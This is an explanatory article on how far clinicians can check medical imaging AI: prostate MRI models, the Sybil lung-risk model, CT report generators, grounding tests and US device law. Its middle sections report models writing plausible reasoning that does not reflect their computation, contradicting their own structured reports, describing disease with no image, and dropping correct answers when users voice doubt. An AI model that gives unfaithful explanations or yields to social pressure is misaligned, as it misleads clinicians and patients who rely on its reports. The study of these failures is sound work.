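Some radiologists agree. In Orenstein's *Inside the Algorithm*, Judy Gichoya of Emory University compares models with MRI scanners, whose images she can interpret without understanding the physics as a physicist would. Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland compares models with drugs. Raym Geis, a radiologist in Colorado, adds that checking why an output is wrong is extra work for people who already have too many scans to read.

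These comparisons are weaker than they appear. Gichoya says she can also tell when an MRI image is too poor for a diagnosis. If the patient moved, for example, the image is blurred. But a model's wrong answer looks just like a right one. A doctor who prescribes a drug for high blood pressure can measure the patient's blood pressure a month later and change the drug if necessary. Radiologists rarely get feedback on a diagnosis that quickly.

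A model's track record also has to hold at the hospital that relies on it. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) describes a model that found 20 of 21 cancers in its developers' own scans. On an outside collection, its AUC was about 0.49, no better than chance. Chen's model was tested far more carefully, but its AUC still fell from 0.91 on the training scans to 0.73 and 0.79 on the two test sets. Geis considers such changes in the data a more serious problem than the lack of explanations.

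### The case for reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that researchers can establish a model's reliability without knowing how it works, but think its reasons are still valuable because doctors can use them to improve their own judgement. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If she had found the association spurious, she would have had equally good grounds to reject the advice. If the model were opaque, she could only decide whether to defer to it.

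In this argument, Lim and colleagues count an explanation only if it closely matches how the model reached its answer, and they acknowledge that this demanding condition may be impossible to meet for the most accurate models. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and models more accurate together. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that there is little evidence either way.

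In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a radiologist who always accepted the model's answer would have been right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the assisted radiologists. This supports London's view. But the radiologists had been right in 72 of their 181 disagreements with the model, and if they had known which ones, their accuracy would have been 81 per cent. An overall accuracy figure can't help them tell which disagreements they are right about, but a good explanation might. Siegel says he would find explanations most useful when he disagrees with the model.

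### Two men with a marked lesion

Suppose Chen's model outlines the 6 mm spot in the 70-year-old man. In the second experiment, 28 of its 48 positive answers were right, so judging by that record, the probability that it is right about this spot is about 58 per cent. But that figure is an average over lesions of every size, and the model may do much worse on small ones.

If the output also includes reasons, "markedly dark on the ADC map" and "markedly bright on the diffusion image", the radiologist can check both in a minute. If only one is true, the spot scores 3 instead of 4, and she has a specific reason to doubt the output.

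She would probably still recommend a biopsy because of his blood tests. His level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often rises with prostate cancer, had doubled from 3.13 to 6.38 in about three years. Dividing the latest level by the volume of his prostate, 33 cm³, gives a PSA density of 0.19, and many doctors become concerned above 0.15. Neither the model's record nor its reasons include these results. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a study of how much such clinical context adds to prostate MRI models.

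The man who had BCG is a harder case. The radiologist can learn almost nothing from the model's record, since few men in any test set will have had the treatment. Checking the model's reasons doesn't expose the error either, because his lesion really is dark on one image and bright on the other. A hurried radiologist might confirm both features and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

A faithful explanation could still help her if she knows about the BCG. If the model used only those two features, inflammation accounts for both, and the model's answer shouldn't make her more suspicious of cancer than the images already do. If the features only accompany the diagnosis, she can't draw that conclusion, because the model may have responded to something else that separates cancer from inflammation. Either way, he may need a biopsy, since men who have had bladder cancer can also get prostate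 cancer.

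## Future lung cancer risk from CT: predictions with nothing visible to check

Sybil, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single low-dose CT scan, the kind that screening programmes offer to smokers. It gives an estimate even when the scan shows nothing suspicious, whereas the prostate model outlined a spot that the radiologist could examine.

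Sybil's training scans came from the National Lung Screening Trial. The trial enrolled Americans aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*). The developers used more than 26,000 of these scans, with labels that recorded whether and when doctors diagnosed lung cancer. They also marked the tumours on hundreds of scans because an early tumour takes up a tiny part of a scan (MIT News, *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer*).

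The model outputs six percentages: the risk of lung cancer within one year, within two years, and so on up to six. AuntMinnie's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* describes a 54-year-old heavy smoker whose predicted risk was 13.1 per cent within one year and 31.2 per cent within six. He had a visible 1.5 cm nodule, which grew and proved to be cancer two years later.

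*Sybil*, by Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues, reported the original results in 2023. For cancer within one year, the AUC was 0.92 on scans held back from the trial, 0.86 at Massachusetts General and 0.94 at a hospital in Taiwan. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk* gives lower six-year figures, 0.75 for the trial and 0.74 for Taiwan.

### Cancers already on the scan and cancers still to come

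The most useful newer test separates cancers visible on the first scan from those that appeared later. In *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*, Lee, Chae and colleagues (2025) ran Sybil on stored scans of 18,057 people from an Asian health check-up centre. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 92 of them within six years.

| Smoking history | AUC for visible cancers (one year) | AUC for future cancers (six years) |
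|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Light or none | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Sybil was very good at recognising cancers that a radiologist could also look for. Its forecasts of future cancer were only fair in heavy smokers and barely better than guessing in people who had smoked little or not at all. The two groups had 24 and 41 cancers, so the estimates of its accuracy are uncertain.

A model can have a respectable six-year AUC even if it performs much worse on cancers that were not visible on the first scan. Suppose 40 of 100 cancers were visible on that scan, and the AUC was 0.94 for those and 0.60 for the other 60. The combined AUC would be 0.4 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.60, or about 0.74.

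Other recent results are mixed. MedPath's *AI Lung Cancer Risk Model Sybil Validated in Predominantly Black Patient Population* reports a one-year AUC of 0.94 among 2,092 people in Chicago, 62 per cent of whom were Black and 68 of whom developed cancer. This is reassuring because the original American participants were overwhelmingly white. North Carolina Medical Society's *AI Model Predicts Future Lung Cancer Risk* describes good performance at one and six years among more than 21,000 people who had chosen to have a scan. But *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* found a one-year AUC of only 0.666 in hospital patients. Many of these patients had been scanned with injected dye, unlike the people in the training data, but excluding them raised the AUC only to 0.678.

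The tests in Asia and Chicago used stored scans, so they can't show whether patients benefit when doctors act on the scores. Harvard Medical School reported that the developers planned a prospective trial to find out how Sybil complements radiologists' work.

### Why looking again doesn't help

Suppose a 61-year-old woman who has smoked a pack a day for 35 years has a screening scan. The radiologist finds no nodule and reports the scan as negative. Sybil gives her a 2 per cent risk of cancer within one year and a 10 per cent risk within six.

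The radiologist can search the scan again, and if he finds a nodule he overlooked, the score has been useful. If he finds nothing, he has learned little about whether the forecast is right, because the cancer may not exist yet, or the score may reflect the general condition of the patient's lungs. Nothing he can see on the scan would refute the forecast, whereas he can dismiss a circle drawn around a blood vessel because he can see the vessel.

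Jeremy Wohlwend, one of Sybil's developers, told MIT News that the model had some power to predict which lung would develop cancer even when people "couldn't quite see where the cancer was". Sybil can display a kind of heatmap called an attention map, but Hall (2025), in *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?*, quotes Lee's group as saying that these maps are a limited explanation, particularly for cancers that are not yet visible.

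Older risk formulas are easier to check. The Brock model, for example, combines a nodule's size, type and position with the patient's age, sex, family history and emphysema (lung damage common in smokers). A radiologist can remeasure the nodule and correct a wrong age. But *Performance of lung cancer prediction models* (Li, 2025) points out that such formulas require a radiologist to find and describe a nodule first. Nobody could therefore use one for this woman.

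### What a 10 per cent risk means

If Sybil's scores are calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people with a six-year risk of 10 per cent will develop lung cancer within six years. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 3

so anything from about 4 to 16 cancers would be unsurprising. If 20 people developed cancer, the scores would almost certainly be too low. A developer who wants to distinguish a true risk of 10 per cent from one of 12 needs thousands of people, followed for six years.

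One patient's outcome is very weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was correct. Suppose the radiologist thinks the woman's true risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 5 per cent, and six years later she does not have lung cancer. That outcome had a probability of 90 per cent under the first figure and 95 per cent under the second, so the probability that 5 per cent was correct rises only from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent.

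Good calibration also doesn't make a score informative. A model that gave everyone in Lee's study a risk of 0.5 per cent would have been well calibrated, because about that share developed cancer, but it couldn't have distinguished the people who developed cancer from those who didn't. A score can also match a group's average risk while being wrong for everyone in the group. For example, 100 people with a 10 per cent score might include 50 heavy smokers, nine of whom develop cancer, and 50 people who have never smoked, one of whom does. Ten of the 100 develop cancer, as predicted, but the risk was 18 per cent for the smokers and 2 per cent for the others.

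Sybil's developers adjusted its scores after training to match observed cancer rates. But in the hospital patients with persistent nodules, the scores were too low for low-risk nodules and too high for high-risk ones. Other lung cancer models also misestimate risk in particular groups. HealthDay's *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a test of 16 models for choosing whom to screen, not including Sybil. Eleven of them predicted less than three-quarters of the cancers that Black participants developed.

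### The choices after a high score and a clean scan

The woman's doctor could ignore the score and scan her again in a year, as usual. If she is one of the two in 100 who will develop cancer in that year, the diagnosis may come several months later than it could have.

Massachusetts General Hospital suggests that people with a negative scan and a high score might need closer follow-up. If the doctor ordered an extra scan at six months for 100 women like her, the scans would at best find the two cancers expected that year earlier, and perhaps catch one or two that would have appeared later. Smyth gives a false-positive rate of 14 per cent for radiologists' standard criteria on the trial's first scans, which would mean about 14 false alarms here. The real number should be lower, because the radiologist can compare the new scan with the old one. But if the women's true risk is a fifth of what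 Sybil calculated, the scans would catch fewer than one cancer.

An extra scan that found no cancer wouldn't rule out cancer later, either. If the woman gets through the first year without cancer, her risk over the remaining five is still (10 − 2) / (100 − 2), or about 8 per cent. A doctor who thought a 10 per cent risk justified extra scans would have almost as much reason to continue them.

The doctor could instead order a more detailed test immediately, such as a PET scan, which shows tissue that takes up a lot of sugar. But PET would expose her to more radiation and often misses very small tumours. A biopsy is impossible because there is nowhere to aim the needle. The doctor can urge her to stop smoking, but would do that whatever the score. Telling her the score may worry her for six years.

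If the woman had never smoked, the choice would be harder to justify. Sybil would still produce a percentage, but Lee's results suggest that it would contain very little information about her future risk.

### Shortcut learning

Relying on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung is an example of shortcut learning. A model can also use the type of scanner or the hospital as a shortcut.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 scans from a cancer centre, where 200 patients later develop cancer, and 1,000 from a screening clinic, where 20 do, and the two sites use different scanners. A model that detects only which scanner was used could give every patient at the centre a 20 per cent risk and every patient at the clinic a 2 per cent risk. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its AUC would be 0.73, close to Sybil's six-year figure. Within either site, it would be no better than chance at predicting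 who would develop cancer. If the clinic switched to the centre's type of scanner, the model would give all the clinic's patients a 20 per cent risk.

In *Virtual-Eyes*, Hoq, Larson-Prior and Prior (2025) looked for this kind of dependence in Sybil. They wrote a program that removes the slices above and below the lungs, which show mostly neck and abdomen. They then ran Sybil on the original and trimmed scans of 153 people, 36 of whom had cancer.

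| | Original scans | Trimmed scans |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.886 | 0.837 |
| Sensitivity | 72.2% | 55.6% |
| Specificity | 86.3% | 90.6% |

Sybil detected 26 of the 36 cancers on the original scans and 20 on the trimmed ones. Hoq and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that Sybil used context outside the lungs, perhaps as a shortcut. But Sybil had never trained on trimmed scans, so the unfamiliar input alone could have caused the drop. The trimming program also tends to remove slices with very little lung in them, which may include the tips of the lungs.

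A model can legitimately use some information from outside a nodule. Gaur and colleagues note that Sybil's developers could use the model to identify a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status from the scan, and smoking causes lung cancer. But if the woman's 10 per cent risk mostly reflects her 35 years of smoking, which her doctor already knew about, the doctor would count the same fact twice by treating the score as a new warning.

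### Removing and adding nodules

In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) investigated what Sybil bases its predictions on by editing CT scans and measuring how its output changed. They trained a second model to fill a blanked-out part of a scan with realistic tissue, which let them replace a nodule with healthy-looking lung or insert a nodule from another patient.

Two radiologists tried to tell real healthy tissue from the replacements and were right 57 per cent of the time, statistically no better than guessing. The researchers then removed each patient's nodules in every possible combination and ran Sybil on each version. In most scans, the results fitted a simple sum:

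log-odds of cancer ≈ background + contribution of each nodule + effects of pairs of nodules

Suppose a scan has one nodule, which adds 1.2 to a background log-odds of −3.0. The total is −1.8, a risk of 14.2 per cent. Without the nodule, the risk would be 4.7 per cent, so the nodule accounts for two-thirds of the risk.

Sybil's weighting of nodules was often sensible. In one false alarm, it gave most weight to a large, dense nodule that a radiologist would also have found worrying. It also gave more weight to nodules in the upper lobes of the lungs, where nodules are more likely to be cancerous. But for a sizeable group of confirmed cancers, the nodules contributed almost nothing to the score. In one of these cases, Sybil correctly gave a high risk, but nearly all of that risk came from the background, and each cancerous nodule on its own lowered the score.

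The researchers also replaced other areas that Sybil's attention map highlighted. In a patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes, the stickers on the chest that record the heartbeat. Perhaps people with electrodes in the training data were more often seriously ill. A radiologist can see the electrodes on the scan but can't tell that they doubled the predicted risk. In other patients, the score depended partly on what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown, or on an enlarged thyroid gland.

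The researchers found a weakness near the edge of the lung by inserting 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans. Cancerous nodules generally raised the score less when they were close to the lung's outer lining, while distance from the lining made little difference for benign ones. This weakness is worrying because the most common type of lung cancer usually starts in the outer part of the lung. However, distance alone explained only 7 per cent of the variation, so a radiologist couldn't use it to correct an individual score.

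These experiments are much better evidence than an attention map, because they measure how Sybil's score changes when the scan is altered. They still have limits. The electrodes and gown snaps are individual cases, so nobody knows how many scores such objects distort. The replacement tissue may contain faults that affect Sybil but that radiologists don't notice. The researchers analysed Sybil's base risk, to which the model adds the risk for each year. The base risk closely tracks the yearly scores, but the researchers could have missed a flaw that affects only the long-term forecasts.

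The method is also least useful when the scan is clean, because with no nodule to remove, the woman's whole score is background. The researchers found some evidence that the background rises with age, which Sybil may infer from bone density, but they didn't fully separate the background into its components. Replacing one small area at a time works for an electrode but poorly for a signal spread through both lungs or the whole skeleton.

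### What a developer can check and a clinician can't

| Question | Developer with many scans | Clinician with one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Do people with higher scores get more cancer? | Compare the scores with later diagnoses | One outcome can't show this |
| Is a 10 per cent risk really 10 per cent? | Count the cancers among people with that score | One outcome can't show this |
| Do electrodes raise the score? | Remove them from many scans and run the model again | The electrodes are visible, but their effect isn't |
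| Does the model work for this kind of patient? | Test each group separately | Compare the patient with the groups in published tests |

Differences in a model's performance between groups of patients are especially hard to notice in the clinic. Gaur and colleagues tested Sybil on 5,911 scans and found an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men, a gap that the clinical factors they examined didn't explain. A radiologist who saw a few cancers a year could work for decades without noticing it.

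The woman's doctor can still check whether to take the score seriously. She is a heavy smoker of about the right age, so she resembles the people in the training data. The doctor can also ask how the scanner's software produced the images. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* notes that Sybil's scores change with slice thickness and with the kernel, a setting that makes images sharper or smoother. If the hospital still has the raw data, it can produce a second set of images without scanning her again. If the score then fell from 10 to 4 per cent, the doctor would have good reason not to act on it. An unchanged score would be a weaker reason to trust it, because both sets of images would show the same electrodes, gown and lungs.

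## Written reasoning from models that report CT and MRI scans

Sybil gives a radiologist six percentages and nothing to compare with the scan. Vision-language models give far more to compare, because they produce text in response to an image and a request. Some write a full report on a CT or MRI scan, with paragraphs of reasoning that read like a radiologist's.

### How a scan becomes text

*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind for chest and abdominal CT, which the chipmaker NVIDIA developed with several hospitals and universities. The software crops the scan to a cube 384 mm wide and divides the cube into 13,824 blocks, each 16 mm across. A network converts each block into a list of numbers and passes the lists, with each block's position, to a language model.

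The language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the scan, the request and the words already written:

P(text) = P(word 1 | scan, request) × P(word 2 | scan, request, word 1) × …

Because each word also depends on the words before it, a model can write a fluent report while making little use of the scan. Suppose 95 of every 100 training reports state that there is no fluid around the heart. A model that always wrote this sentence would match the radiologist 95 per cent of the time and miss every patient who had the fluid. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) warns that such language patterns can produce fluent descriptions that overlook abnormalities or give them the wrong attributes.

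The model writes its reasoning in the same way. Training makes the text resemble a radiologist's explanation but does not check it against the network's calculation, so the reasoning can be plausible even if it does not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis.

### How NV-Reason-CT learned to write reasoning

Radiologists recorded themselves talking through their reading of CT scans, including their doubts and the possibilities they rejected. Because the number of recordings was limited, the developers used the transcripts as examples for rewriting ordinary reports as first-person narrations. In one rewritten report, which described tiny, mostly calcified nodules, the speaker is reassured by the calcium because it suggests old, harmless disease. This reasoning is medically sound, but it isn't a record of how anyone read that scan.

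The model first learned to reproduce these narrations, along with reports and answers to questions, about 550,000 examples in all. In a second stage, it wrote 16 reports for each scan, and the training program shifted its parameters towards the reports with the highest reward:

reward = 2 × (agreement on the list of findings) + 0.5 × (correct format) − (penalty for a bad length)

Suppose the reference list is lung mass, enlarged lymph nodes and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the model lists lung mass, enlarged lymph nodes and emphysema. Two of the three findings on each list match, so the agreement is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. The reward stays the same even if the text puts the mass in the wrong lung. The second stage therefore improved the list of findings without checking the sentences meant to support it.

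The finished reasoning reads well. For one patient, it covers the lungs, lymph nodes, heart and bones in order, and explains why calcium in a lung mass is not reassuring when the nearby lymph nodes are so enlarged. But some of it can't be a true account of how the model works. In answer to a question about the same patient, the model wrote, "I review the lung windows and focus on the dominant mass-like abnormality." Lung windows are display settings for viewing lung tissue, but the model receives one fixed set of brightness values and has no display settings to change.

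The model also doesn't seem to need its written reasoning. In its developers' test on 30 abdominal findings, its average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false findings) was 0.77 when it answered yes or no immediately and 0.75 when it wrote reasoning first. The model could evidently reach most of its answers without the reasoning, though the reasoning may still change some. The developers, Myronenko and colleagues, state that the reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation.

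On 3,002 chest CT images from a public collection, the model had an average F1 of 0.61 across 18 findings, higher than any other single model in the developers' comparison. A model would score 0.61 if, for example, it reported a finding in 100 patients, was right about 61 of them, and missed it in 39 others who had it. The model's scores ranged from 0.86 for pleural effusion to 0.43 for thickening of the fine partitions in the lung. In a separate test on 43 patients with a clot in the lungs and 43 without, its F1 for clots was 0.28.

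### One scan, two accounts

The developers published a structured report on one patient's chest and another on the same patient's abdomen. With each report, they published a longer piece of reasoning that the model wrote from the same images.

| | Structured report | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spine | A mass beside the spine, with destruction of one vertebra | Several dense spots in the vertebrae, and no mass beside them |
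| Pancreas | Normal | A mass close to the pancreas |
| Right kidney | A cyst, and spots too small to identify | A mass |
| Aorta | Normal width | Normal width, with "a seven-vessel aortic arch" and a normal three-vessel branching pattern |

A normal aortic arch has three main branches, so a radiologist would immediately recognize the seven vessels as an error. The two accounts of the spine are more dangerous because each is believable alone. A mass that has destroyed a vertebra can threaten the spinal cord, and a radiologist who asked only for the reasoning would read that there was no such mass. The images were identical, so the contradictions must come from the different requests or from randomness in the model's choice of words.

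The structured report itself contains no reasons. Instead of reasoning, the model wrote only that it would produce a structured report with a concise impression.

### Two radiologists and ten cases

The developers also asked two American radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, to try the model on ten CT scans, two normal and eight abnormal. Each radiologist first read a scan alone, took a short break, and then read it again with the model's reasoning and report, which they could copy and edit. The average time they reported fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. They strongly agreed that the reasoning was correct and that it was free of unsupported statements, averaging 4.75 out of 5 on each.

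The time saving is hard to interpret because the reading with the model always came second. A radiologist who has just spent 26 minutes on a scan already knows what is in it, and would probably have been much faster the second time even without the model. This order also made the model's text unusually easy to check. In a hospital, radiologists would want to skip the first 26-minute reading, so they would have to judge the text without having read the scan carefully.

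Ten cases are also far too few to show that serious errors are rare. A model that made a serious error in one report out of ten would make none in ten reports about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that made a serious error in one out of four would make none about 6 per cent of the time. The two radiologists liked the output, but the researchers had no independent reference standard, so the study can't show whether the radiologists overlooked any errors. The researchers call the study preliminary.

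### Liver reports built from a short list of words

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MRI2Rep*, ran a larger and better-controlled test on liver MRI. Their model chooses from 24 codes instead of composing sentences. The codes describe the liver as a whole and give the type, location and number of up to eight lesions. A separate program then inserts them into ready-made sentences, such as one that reports a "definite" liver cancer in a named part of the liver. The reports' fluency and confident wording therefore come from the templates. The researchers also varied the phrasing so that readers couldn't recognise the model's reports by their style.

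Two radiologists judged 40 of the model's reports and 60 original ones against the MRI scans, without knowing which were which. They found 75 and 70 per cent of the model's reports acceptable, compared with 95 and 100 per cent of the originals. Those percentages imply that they disagreed about at least five of the 100 reports, so the reported kappa of 0.97, which would mean near-perfect agreement, can't be right, because kappa could be at most 0.95.

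The acceptance rates also seem high given the model's accuracy on all 383 test patients. Measured against the original reports, it found no lesion in 24 per cent of the patients who had one, and reported at least one in about 32 per cent of those who had none. Two of the three possible scores counted as "acceptable", so some accepted reports may have contained errors that the radiologists considered minor.

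In one published example, the model correctly reported two lesions but added a third that did not exist. In another, it reported two active tumours in a patient who had only the after-effects of ablation, a treatment that destroys a tumour inside the body, often with heat. Ablated tissue can take up dye much as a living tumour does. Patients with earlier ablation accounted for 34.1 per cent of the model's false findings, and Li and colleagues suggest adding treatment history to its input. Until that history is added, the radiologist has information that the model lacks, as in the case of the man whose BCG treatment had inflamed his prostate.

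### What sentences add, and what they cost

A written claim, like a mark or the prostate model's PI-RADS features, gives the radiologist something specific to compare with the scan. If a report describes a tumour in the right posterior part of the liver, she can check that area directly. Contradictions also help, because a radiologist who had read both accounts of the spine would know that at least one was wrong.

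But every sentence takes time to check. The reasoning about the patient's chest contains more than 20 claims, and checking 20 at 15 seconds each would take five minutes. If each claim had a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of texts with 20 claims would still contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). A hurried radiologist will probably check the alarming claims and skip the routine ones, such as the absence of a mass beside the spine.

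Radiologists can see invented findings in a report, but an omission leaves no sentence to check, so they have to search the whole scan for it, as they do for missing marks. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026) gives results for a chest CT model on 2,984 scans, which readers can use to calculate the numbers of invented and omitted findings.

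| Finding | Scans with it | Correctly reported | Omitted | Reported wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 1,344 | about 753 | about 591 | about 780 |
| Fluid around the heart | 215 | about 132 | about 83 | about 423 |

A radiologist who checked every reported nodule could remove all 780 false ones, but the 591 omissions would remain.

Some omissions follow from a model's design. NV-Reason-CT can't report anything outside its 384 mm cube, although its report may read as complete. The liver model has no code for a kidney tumour, so it couldn't report one even if it appeared at the edge of the scan.

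Researchers also have to look for omissions deliberately. *HalluCXR* (2026) tests six models on 856 chest X-rays. It includes an open request to describe everything visible, which can reveal what a model leaves out. Its yes-or-no questions about named findings reveal less, because the right answer to 79 per cent of them is yes and a model that always answered yes would score well.

### Tests that remove or change the image

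*CheXthought* (2026) tested whether chest X-ray models' reasoning depends on the image by asking each model to interpret an X-ray step by step without giving it one. Every model described disease every time. Detailed, orderly reasoning is therefore no evidence that a model has used an image. A model that invents findings without an image may still use the image when it has one, so the result doesn't show that its ordinary reports are false.

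*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, all of which require an image, such as an X-ray or CT scan. It compared the answers and explanations that models gave with the real image and with a blank one. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) also used 60 questions from this exam, to test whether a model abandons an answer more readily when it never had the image. When the researchers expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model abandoned 62.5 per cent of its answers with the real image and 51.8 per cent with the blank. When they claimed that others agreed on a different answer, it abandoned nearly all its answers in both conditions. A doctor therefore learns little by asking a model whether it is sure. The model pointed out the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer only four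 to six.

Replacing a patient's scans with someone else's is a better test than replacing them with blanks, because a blank is unlike anything in the training data and may confuse a model simply for that reason. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) tested a model that writes follow-up reports and is usually given the patient's previous report. The score measures how much the findings in the model's report overlap with those in the radiologist's.

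| | Patient's own scans | Another patient's scans |
|---|---|---|
| With the previous report | 0.384 | 0.345 |
| Without the previous report | 0.260 | 0.206 |

Even reports on two different patients score 0.247 against each other, because brain MRI reports resemble one another. In the usual arrangement, only 0.039 of the 0.384 score, about 10 per cent, depended on having the right patient's scans. The score may understate the scans' importance, since one new tumour matters far more than its share of the text. But follow-up scans are meant to detect change, and a model that mostly repeats the previous report will do worst when something has changed.

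These tests show whether the image affects the text, but not whether the stated reasons affect the answer. Researchers can test that by editing the reasoning. If a model's text cites a bright rim as its reason for diagnosing glioblastoma, they can change it to "no bright rim" and have the model continue from there. If the diagnosis stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that reason. If the diagnosis changes, the reason may have mattered, or the model may just follow whatever text it receives. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that earlier tests didn't separate these two explanations and that such deference to the text is a dominant problem in medical models. It therefore adds controls for where the reasoning came from.

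*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) introduces a measure of the claims that a model still makes in its reasoning after the image is removed. *S-Chain* (2025) reports that models trained on written reasoning often name the right kind of anatomy but give little attention to the coordinates of the area they are supposed to describe. Their reasoning may correctly describe how a tumour usually looks without describing the tumour in the patient's scan.

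### Programs that check the statements

If radiologists have too many sentences to check, software might check some of them. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a detector that takes each phrase in a report, alters the part of the image that the phrase seems to describe, and runs the model again, much as researchers removed nodules from Sybil's scans. If the model still reports the same finding, the phrase probably didn't come from that part of the image.

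*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that compare a statement about a chest X-ray with the radiologist's report and with a medical text that the statement cites. A textbook sentence may support the statement that a heart is of normal size, but the statement is still wrong if the patient's report describes an enlarged heart.

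The researchers set each program to accept 90 per cent of supported statements. Programs trained on examples of contradiction then accepted 23.9 per cent of the AI-written statements that the report contradicted, compared with 83.0 per cent for programs trained without such examples. The programs trained without them had still passed the usual tests, which change the cited text but never the patient's report. If a model wrote 100 statements, of which 80 were supported and 20 contradicted the report, the programs trained on contradictions would accept about five of the 20 and reject about eight of the 80.

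The researchers suggest that such programs could check AI statements before clinicians read them. The programs need a radiologist's report to compare the statements with, because they never examine the X-ray. They could therefore help a doctor who receives an AI summary of a scan that a radiologist has already reported, but they can't help the radiologist who has to write the report.

Automatic checks can also block correct statements. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, simulated six AI systems that wrote summaries from invented patient records, without any images. Fixed rules and a second language model together reduced the share of tasks with a serious error from 19.4 to 13.2 per cent, but 64 to 68 per cent of the actions they blocked would have caused no error. In records that contained a misleading document, 58 per cent of the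 wrong statements cited that document, so a reader who checked those citations would have found a real source for a false statement.

### Correct claims about a poor prediction

Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Reasoning*, strictly tied each claim to its evidence. They used a model that predicts from brain MRI scans of patients with glioblastoma whether a gene called MGMT is methylated. Methylation is a chemical change related to how well the drug temozolomide works. The model bases its prediction on 1,728 measurements of each tumour. The system gives each measurement an identification number and labels it low, moderate or high compared with 611 patients in Pennsylvania.

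An explanation might state that the tumour's edge takes up dye very unevenly and cite the measurement by its record number. A language model converts the sentence into a fixed form, and ordinary rule-based code looks up the record. The code checks that the measurement belongs to this patient, comes from the stated type of MRI image and part of the tumour, and has the stated label. It also rejects any claim that the measurement causes the gene's state, or that the prediction confirms that state.

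The rules identified every deliberate error in 6,620 test claims. The conversion step also made no mistakes, but the researchers tested it on only 24 short texts, which they had written themselves in a regular style.

The prediction, however, was little better than chance. On 331 patients from other hospitals, its AUC was 0.543, and the confidence interval included 0.5, the value for guessing. It was right about 181 patients, and always answering "unmethylated" would have been right equally often, since 181 of the tumours were unmethylated.

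The explanations could pass every check even when the predictions failed, because the rules compare a claim with a stored measurement and never use the true state of the gene. The checks can therefore confirm that a tumour has the stated feature, but not that the feature predicts anything. The researchers also simulated predictions that ranged from good (an AUC of 0.90) to random, and the explanations still passed every check, as the rules guaranteed.

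Even a faithful explanation doesn't close this gap. The system's explanations list the five measurements that contributed most to each prediction, so they reflect what the model used. But the model gave one patient with a methylated tumour only a 29 per cent probability of methylation. A doctor could confirm every measurement behind that figure and still have no reason to believe it. To judge the prediction, she would also need the model's track record, which in this case is poor enough to justify ignoring it.

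The labels can also mislead. The evidence for that patient included low brightness in parts of the tumour, but brightness depends heavily on the scanner and on how software has processed the images. Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova relabelled the 331 patients by comparing them with one another instead of with the patients in Pennsylvania. For a typical measurement of shape, 92 per cent of patients kept the same label, compared with only 25 per cent for a typical measurement of brightness. A label of "low" brightness may therefore reflect the hospital's equipment more than the tumour.

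## Law and liability: who must check, and with what information

A radiologist who wants to judge a finding by the model's track record has to get that record, usually from the manufacturer. Device law in the United States and the European Union affects how much manufacturers disclose. If a radiologist misses a disease that the model found, a jury may have to decide whether she was careful enough.

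### The American exemption for advice that a clinician can review

In December 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device (21 U.S.C. § 360j(o)). The exemption covers software that analyses medical information and supports decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, provided that the clinician can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and need not rely mainly on them.

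The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a model that analyses CT or MRI scans is a device no matter how clear its explanations are.

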